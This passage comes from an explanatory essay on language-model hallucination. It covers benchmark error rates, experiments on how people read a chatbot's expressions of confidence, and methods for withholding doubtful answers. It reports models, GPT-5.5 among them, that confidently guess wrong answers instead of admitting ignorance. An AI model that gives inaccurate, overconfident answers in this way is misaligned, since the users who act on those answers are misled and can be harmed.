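For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score was 54 and the hallucination rate 11%. Working per 100 questions, that gives two equations:

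c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11c = 65, so c is about 58.6 and i is about 4.6. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but nearly five times as many wrong ones.

The table adds three earlier models, with counts per 100 questions calculated the same way and rounded. The first three rows come from the original version of the test, which was easier for most models.

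| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Correct, as a share of correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

A model can be highly accurate yet poor at recognizing what it doesn't know. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on the test, but its hallucination rate was 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026). Earlier that year, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22%, though it was well behind the leading models in general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

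Of the two newest models in the table, Fable 5.1 is better when errors do little harm, and Carbon is better when they do more. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, Fable scores 68 − 22L per 100 questions and Carbon scores 58.6 − 4.6L, so Fable is ahead only if L is below about 0.54. At L = 3, Fable scores 2 and Carbon about 45, and at L = 9, Fable scores −130 and Carbon about 17.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declines to answer almost every question gets a low rate even if it cannot tell what it knows. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, at 4%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, which puts its accuracy at about 48% or less. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed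 the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

The test also doesn't show how many correct answers a cautious model withholds. Carbon gave a partial answer or none on 37 questions in 100, and it might have got some of them right if forced to guess. Its lower accuracy could therefore reflect less knowledge than Fable's, more caution, or both. Moon avoided this problem by also asking every question with a prompt that forbade abstaining. Moon's results also suggest that the test's prompt, which recommends abstention, may account for some of the caution. People who type a bare question into a chatbot may see more guessing than these scores imply.

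Even so, the improvement is large. When the test first appeared in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by never answering. The best score was 4.8. A year later it was 54, on harder questions.

The models released in November 2026 have raised accuracy further. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy. But a model can lead on accuracy and still guess at nearly everything it doesn't know, as GPT-5.5 did.

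Developers now have some reason to care whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%. Suppose Carbon had guessed on all 37 of the questions it did not fully answer and got a tenth of them right. Its accuracy would have risen by almost 4 points, but its hallucination rate would have gone from 11% to 100%. Its overall score would have fallen by about 4 points, more than its one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

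Companies' own hallucination figures are harder to use. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's post on the day it announced GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for the previous model went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A rate also means little without its denominator. Carbon's 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions are 7% of the answers that were either right or wrong, and 11% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

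### How far premise 5 holds

Earlier, we counted a signal as good enough if using it beat both answering everything and answering nothing. The last column of the table of scores shows the share of each model's answers that are correct, which lets us compare using those answers with answering nothing. On average, using them is better if that share exceeds the user's threshold. Someone who needs answers to be at least 90% likely to be right would gain from relying on Carbon's, at 93%, and lose by relying on Fable 5.1's, at 76%, unless another signal separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. For someone who needs 99%, neither model's own abstentions are enough.

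These shares are averages over 42 topics, and the test's makers chose difficult questions, so both models should do better on everyday ones.

Premise 5 is mostly false for small open models that have to decide for themselves whether to answer. When told the 75% threshold without the added line, all 12 of Moon's versions scored lower than they would have by never answering. One larger model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than it would have by never answering, so size or training can help. With a few hundred labelled questions and outside software to apply the threshold, even the small models supply a usable signal, as long as the threshold is near 50% and the questions resemble the labelled ones.

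Among the leading models, whether premise 5 holds depends more on the particular model than on how advanced it is. In late 2025, Kalai and colleagues tested four of them, and at stated penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored worse than if they had answered nothing. The results from Google's Carbon a year later would beat answering nothing at both penalties. Google at first offered Carbon only to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, so the best evidence for premise 5 came from a model that most people could not yet use.

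## What users do with signals of confidence and doubt

Two parts of the argument are claims about people. Premise 2 is that users cannot pick out errors from the text alone, and half of premise 4 is that users who learn that an answer is doubtful will do something better than act on it. The experiments that test these claims mostly used models from 2022 to early 2025, but how people read an answer has probably changed less than the models have.

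### Learning where an AI fails

Someone who uses an AI repeatedly forms a mental model of its errors, a set of beliefs about where it succeeds and where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how this happens with a simulated classifier, a few years before chatbots became common. In their notation, the AI gives an output h(x) for an input x, and its error boundary f records whether that output is correct. The user's mental model m makes the same judgment from x′, the features that the user can see:

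f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}  m : x′ → {T, F}

A user who misjudges whether the model is right will either accept an error or throw away a correct answer.

Online workers played a game in which shapes passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark each one as defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the right answer, which earned nothing. This is a penalty of L = 4 in the terms used earlier, so a worker should accept only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

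In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. The worker then made a mistake on a red one. Most of these mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, and only later did the worker treat all small circles as a problem. Workers scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, and they generally scored lower when the shapes had more visible features.

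A language model's knowledge boundary is much harder to learn than Marvin's. No short rule describes it, a question has far more features than a coloured shape, and a company can change the boundary suddenly by updating the model. Marvin's users also found out after every round whether they had been right, while people who ask a chatbot for a fact often never do. Even the results for Marvin somewhat overstate how well users did, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones.

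### Guessing from a few successes

People also form expectations about questions they have never tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question x correctly. They then showed how the model had answered another question x′ and asked again. If b is the person's belief that model f will succeed, the change is

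Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Most random pairs of questions produced no change in belief. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs more likely to shift beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks. The shifts were regular enough for software to predict them from the text of the questions.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a more capable model can serve its users worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user recognizes that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it only those questions, and gets 100 correct answers. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all 300 questions, and it gets 100 of them wrong. If each correct answer earns one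 point and each error loses L points, the second model scores 200 − 100L against the first model's 100, so it is the worse choice when L is above 1.

Their results for real models follow this pattern. Larger models fitted people's expectations better when the stakes were low, but when the stakes were high, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them. That result comes from combining predictions of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers, not from observing people delegate work, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

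In an experiment from the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they worked, some with access to GPT-4. The model made consultants faster and better at tasks within its abilities. But on a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with the model, despite being professionals working in their own field, were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than consultants without it.

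### Judging an answer by reading it

Users might not need to know the boundary in advance if they can spot a bad answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited 125 high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. Different groups saw different material beside the answers.

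| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| With an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| With the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| With arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than chance at judging whether it was correct. An argument for the answer made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Arguments for and against it led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, perhaps because an objection gives the reader something specific to examine.

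Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the seven-point improvement from two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The result for the answer alone is more reliable because other experiments found much the same.

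### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Readers see a model's wording but not its probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much readers miss as a result. In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

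For each model, they calculated the expected calibration error and the AUROC twice, once from the model's internal confidence and once from people's estimates. The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUROCs. The table also includes results for wording matched to the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
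|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' own probabilities did so fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was just 0.024, but the discrimination gap was 0.188, the widest of the three models. People could estimate fairly well how often that model was right but could barely tell which of its answers were right, like a user of Model A in the earlier example.

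The "people" rows cover 122 people, who saw the explanation the model gave when simply asked for one. For the other 179, the researchers told the model to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and they also varied whether the explanation was long, short or missing. When it was missing, people saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

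Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Participants' AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings contributes to the problem, since raters tend to prefer long, detailed replies, which would reward models for writing them.

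### When the wording matches the model's confidence

The wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence, they kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept judgments made after "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and those made after "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

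In those cases people's judgments improved for all three models, closing about one-third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which favours this result. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 across every pair of cut-offs they tried, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The experiment may also understate the benefit, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so none could learn to rely on the wording.

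Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. One short explanation that was supposed to express doubt about option A ended by naming D as the correct answer.

Matched wording helped people tell which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the exam-question groups, people also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. When people overruled either model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. When they doubted an answer, they had only their own knowledge to replace it with.

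### Which phrases people heed

Most people heed a blunt expression of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer that came with a particular phrase.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's … | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's … | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess … | 16% |
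| I'm pretty sure it's … | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's … | 68% |
| I'm sure it's … | 88% |
| I am certain it's … | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that.

It also matters whose doubt the phrase expresses. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree with the system less often and get more questions right. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. A reader could take the impersonal version to mean that doctors disagree,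 which is no reason to doubt this answer. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because the more effective wording also makes a program sound more like a person.

Equivalent phrases of confidence or doubt can affect users differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and asked them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. To estimate overreliance, the researchers multiplied the rate at which participants relied on confident wording by the share of GPT-4o's confidently worded exam answers that were wrong.

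| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, and 59% of its expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak. This protected users less than it might seem, because the same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues treat this greater reliance as a danger, but it may be sensible. If speakers of a language often hedge out of politeness, a hedge is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The product used to measure risk also ignores how often a model uses confident wording in each language, so it measures the risk of one confident answer, not of a whole conversation.

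Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. Models rarely express confidence unless asked, so most readers get the kind of answer they are least likely to question.

### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

A system can also display confidence outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this. The team, based partly at Meta, collected its data in 2025 by showing each of 5,151 people in the United States one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics exercise or a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, sources combined with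 confident or doubtful wording, or no signal.

People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers the system marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those it marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Even the answers marked as low-confidence averaged well above the scale's midpoint of 3.

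When Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was correct, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. This doesn't count much against the indicators, because someone who has just learned that an answer is wrong no longer needs a signal that it might be. The small effect before the reveal matters more, but the study's design could have contributed to its size. People rated a single screenshot of a question they had not asked, and they had nothing to gain from judging it well.

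Another explanation is that people disagree about what the signal means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about a confidence percentage. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. A user who reads "85%" as a probability would expect roughly one such answer in seven to be wrong, while a user who thinks the system has already checked the answer has a reason not to check it.

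In a survey of 1,000 users by the same team, 79% said it was important to know when a model is unsure about health advice, and 77% said the same for legal matters. Yet looking online was their most common way of checking an answer, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common. They may be right not to rely on these ratings, because models report their own confidence unevenly.

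Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw each word shaded by the model's uncertainty about it.

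| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answers that were correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The shading can mark a word just because it has several good synonyms, and a page of mostly unshaded words may look reliable.

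The step-by-step display reduced checking. Participants who saw it searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% among those who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a shift from independent checking towards reliance on the model. But a useful signal should reduce checking, provided that people still check the answers that deserve doubt, and there is some evidence that they did. People who saw this display searched for 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right. Among people who saw no uncertainty, there was no clear difference between the two rates.

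None of the displays made final answers more accurate. This may be because the researchers used each method's scores without correcting them for overconfidence. They also balanced their eight questions between right and wrong answers and between high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, nobody could have used it to tell them apart. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what an accurate display would achieve, though it is good evidence that the form of a display changes behaviour.

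### What people do in ordinary conversations

Unlike participants in an experiment, everyday users have not agreed to pay attention to what is on the screen. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real chats recorded up to October 2025. They used a language model to classify each user's next message. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim, 28.7% of users asked for supporting evidence or disputed the claim, and the rest carried on.

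Expressing uncertainty made little difference to how users responded. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty, and the ratio for users who disputed the answer was 4% higher. The wording may not have caused even these small differences, since models may hedge more on questions that users would have queried anyway. The records also don't show when users checked an answer with a search engine, so they probably understate how much people check.

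Users in these chats who wanted to check a claim attributed to "experts" usually had no link to follow. By the researchers' count, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% included a web address. Their method overcounts such appeals, and the saved records may lack links that users saw, but the gap would remain even after a large correction.

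### Whether doubt costs a model its credibility

A company might worry that a model that admits doubt will seem worse than a rival that never does, and at first it does seem slightly worse. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated low-confidence answers as less accurate, regardless of how accurate they were.

Research on human witnesses suggests that confidence can make a witness less credible once an error comes out. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge the testimony of witnesses who differed in confidence. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first. When a detail turned out to be false, a witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility than one who had been unsure, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people look for calibration, and judge by confidence until they have some evidence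 of calibration.

The chatbot data weakly support the same conclusion. After learning whether the answer was correct, people who had seen a high-confidence signal lowered their trust by 0.57 points on average, and those who had seen a low-confidence signal lowered it by 0.41. Part of that difference may only be the loss of the extra trust that the high-confidence signal had produced. The contrast was stronger in the interviews. Participants found a low-confidence label on a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while one said of a high-confidence label on a wrong answer, "I would probably not use AI again."

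Users can reward honest doubt only if they find out which answers were wrong. The lawyers in *Mata* found out from a judge, but someone who asks where a band played its first gig may never find out. A cautious model therefore loses a little credibility each time it hedges and regains it only when users discover a mistake.

### What premises 2 and 4 can bear

Premise 2 is nearly true for people reading about subjects they don't know well. "Cannot" is slightly too strong, since their judgments were a little better than chance in every experiment, but a hospital or law office could not rely on so small a margin. The premise is weaker for people who know the subject. In the study by Palod and colleagues, those who said they knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of the bare answers correctly, although there were few such cases. But feeling knowledgeable is not enough, since Steyvers and colleagues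 found no clear difference between people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly and those who did not.

The user's half of premise 4 involves two steps, noticing the doubt and then finding something better. The earlier example with 1,000 answers and a penalty of L = 9 indicates how much depends on each. There a signal flagged 250 answers, and checking all of them gave a total score of 400. Suppose users now ignore a share r of the flags and act on those answers anyway. The score becomes

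400 − 1,400r

If users ignore more than one flag in seven, they would do better to check every answer, which scores 200. If they ignore more than two in seven, they would do better not to use the model at all. Blunt wording keeps the score above 200 if users ignore it as rarely as people did in the trivia experiment. At the 4% rate for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", the score is 344, but at the 16% rate for "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", it is 176. A model that marked the same answers with "I'm pretty sure" would score −328. Users facing a deadline in a real office probably rely on the model's answers more often than people doing a task where they can choose to look something up with one click.

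The second step is more demanding. The example assumed that a check always finds the right answer. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q, and still takes effort worth 0.8 points. A checked question is then worth

q − 9(1 − q) − 0.8 = 10q − 9.8

which is above zero only if q is greater than 98%. At q = 90%, checking a flagged answer scores −0.8. That is much better than acting on it unchecked, which scores −5.4 on average, but worse than leaving the question unanswered. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported searching carefully and feeling very confident in the results, and got half of the questions wrong.

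Premise 4 is therefore safe to assume for a lawyer who can look up a citation in an official database, but doubtful for a patient using a search engine to check the answer to a hard medical question. When the stakes are high and the user has no dependable source, the system should decline to answer or pass the question to someone who can answer it, rather than offer a hedged guess such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's ...".

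## How deployed systems can act on the boundary

Users can overlook a warning that an answer is doubtful. A developer can keep them from acting on such an answer by connecting the confidence signal to the program around the model, which can withhold the answer or handle it in another way before anyone reads it. What the program should do depends on why the answer is doubtful.

| Reason for doubt | Action | Main cost |
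|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | Ask the user which one they mean | The user's time |
| The answer is in a document the model hasn't seen | Search for it | Delay, fees and unreliable pages |
| The question is too hard for this model | Pass it to a stronger model | A second, more expensive call |
| The question needs expertise or access that no program has | Hand it to a person | Staff time and waiting |
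| None of these can settle the question | Abstain | Correct answers that nobody sees |

In *Unveiling Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models for Trustworthy Information Access*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest a different remedy for each kind of boundary: better prompts for facts a model holds but doesn't produce, retrieval for facts it lacks, and refusals or clarifying questions when no model could answer the question as it stands. But a low confidence score doesn't show which case applies, so a system may need a separate test for ambiguity, or may have to start with the actions that use the fewest resources.

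### Withholding doubtful answers

Abstaining is the simplest option to implement, since the software only has to apply a cut-off to the model's confidence, as in Moon's outside threshold. A model can also be trained to abstain by itself. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison used error rates at equal coverage, because a system can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions.

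At a given coverage c, a system can make fewer errors either by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

Error rate = r₀/c − G₁ − ((1 − c)/c) × G₂

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G₁ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G₂ is the share of the withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, r₀ is 0.2, c is 0.75, G₁ is zero and G₂ is 160/250, which gives the same 5.3% error rate.

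Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method that scores abstentions above errors. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. An external cut-off based on semantic entropy reached 84.6% without any training. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, but only because training had also improved its answers. The researchers therefore trained the models purely for accuracy and used an external cut-off, based on a probe, to decide when to abstain. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other methods.

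The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one reasoning model, and on the other two models the outside cut-off did slightly worse. Its clearer benefit is that a developer can move it at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Withholding still loses some correct answers, since the original model would have got about 15% of the withheld questions right.

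### Setting a cut-off from labelled examples

Suppose a company wants no more than 5% of the answers it releases to be wrong. It can choose a cut-off in four steps:

1. Collect 500 questions typical of the intended use, and have experts mark the model's answers as right or wrong.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident, and count the errors from the top.
3. Find the lowest cut-off at which the error rate still meets the target.
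4. Apply that cut-off to fresh labelled questions.

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the error rate among only the answers added since the previous row.

| Answers released | Confidence of the last one | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate among those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 200 | 91% | 4 | 2.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 83% | 14 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 350 | 78% | 21 | 6.0% | 14% |
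| 500 | 30% | 100 | 20.0% | 53% |

A cut-off of 83% only just meets the target in this sample. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 300 answers would contain 14 or fewer errors nearly half the time. A cut-off of 91% is safer, because a true rate of 5% would produce four or fewer errors in 200 answers less than 3% of the time. The fourth step uses fresh questions to catch a cut-off that passed by luck. If the cut-off fails on them, the company needs new questions for the next attempt, because a cut-off adjusted until it passes on the same questions could also have passed by luck.

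Stricter error targets require many more labeled answers. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a company must check about 300 released answers and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, it must find none in about 3,000.

An error target also differs from the answering threshold L/(1 + L) because it limits the average error rate, while the threshold applies to each answer. With a 6% target, the company could release 350 answers, 94% of them right, but only 86% of the last 50 would be right. If a right answer gains 1 point and an error loses 9, each of those 50 answers loses 0.4 points on average, and the company would do better to withhold them. The last column of the table is therefore more useful than the error rate to a company that knows how much it loses from an error.

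### Conformal abstention

Some methods attach mathematical guarantees to a cut-off. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from how a new example ranks among earlier ones. Each answer gets an uncertainty score u, which is high when the model is unsure. The developer picks α, the share of questions to leave unanswered, and sorts the scores of n labelled examples from lowest to highest. The cut-off τ is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and the system answers when u is at most τ.

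One guarantee covers how often the system answers:

1 − α ≤ P(answers) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 999 examples and α = 0.25, the cut-off is the 750th lowest score. A new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it falls at or below the cut-off 75% of the time. This calculation doesn't use the labels, and it would hold even if the scores were random numbers.

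The other guarantee covers how often the released answers are right:

P(correct | answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

In this formula, c is the number of correct answers among the n examples, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the chance that a correct answer passes the cut-off. If k of the c correct answers have scores at or below τ, then 1 − β is k/(c + 1). The formula is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the chance that a correct answer is released by the chance that an answer is correct, then divides by the chance that any answer is released.

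The earlier example fits this formula if we drop one correct answer from the flagged group. That leaves 999 answers, 799 of them correct, with 710 correct answers among the 750 released. The bound is

(710/800) / 0.751 × 799/999 = 94.5%

In the sample, 94.7% of the released answers are correct, which is only slightly above the guaranteed level. This margin is too small for the guarantee to be reliable for a single deployment, because the formula treats the sample's accuracy, c/n, as the model's true accuracy. With 999 questions, the two can easily differ by two percentage points.

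A guarantee can also hold at a level of accuracy that few users would accept. Xu and colleagues report that, on average across six sets of questions, 75.0% of the answers their system gave were correct, the best result among the methods they compared. Their uncertainty score measures how strongly the MLP layers, which probably hold many of a model's facts, shape the answer's tokens. For a small Gemma model, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based only on token probabilities. The guarantees hold for either score, but a better score gives a higher bound on accuracy.

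### When the questions change

Both guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. Roughly, new questions have to come from the same source as the old ones. People's questions change with the news, the season and the law, so this assumption will often fail.

Suppose a tax assistant answers 75% of questions, and 95% of those answers are right. Parliament then changes the law, and half of its answers now concern the new rules. If the model is as confident in these answers as in the others, but only 40% of them are right, overall accuracy falls to 67.5%. The system still answers 75% of questions, so nothing in its behaviour shows that there is a problem.

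A model that was less confident about the new rules would answer fewer questions. That would break the guarantee on how often it answers, but it would protect users, and the company would notice the drop. Monitoring the answer rate can therefore reveal questions the model is unsure about, but not questions it gets confidently wrong. To find those, the company has to keep labelling a sample of recent answers. Skipping this step is risky. When Moon's cut-off was moved from general trivia to little-known subjects, it did worse than never answering.

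### Asking the user

When a question has several readings, the software can ask which one the user means. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about *The Jungle Book* mean the 2016 film, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and having to answer a follow-up question takes away 0.1 points. Assuming the user means the 2016 film then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If 95% of people meant the 2016 film, the two would score the same. If there are only two possible answers and both are short, it may be best to give both so the user doesn't have to reply again.

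Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that a company could install within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two replies that each failed one requirement, for example by promising installation in two weeks.

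| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more replies, both correct and faulty. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty replies went only from 22 to 24 percentage points, so the questions made people more willing to accept a reply but had little effect on their ability to tell the two apart. Part of the increase for correct replies was probably justified, since those replies fitted the preferences people had just stated.

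People accepted faulty replies 60% of the time when the mistake concerned a topic that a clarifying question had covered, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They may have assumed that the assistant had handled a topic correctly because it had asked about it. Software that asks clarifying questions should therefore check its answer against every requirement the user stated, because the user is less likely to do so.

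### Searching

When a model can search, the boundary that matters to a user is what the model and the documents it finds can support together. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes this boundary as dynamic, because after each search the model has to judge whether it has enough information to answer.

Searching pays when it improves the answer by more than it costs. If the model is right with probability p from memory and s after a search, and an error costs L points, the gain is

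(s − p)(1 + L)

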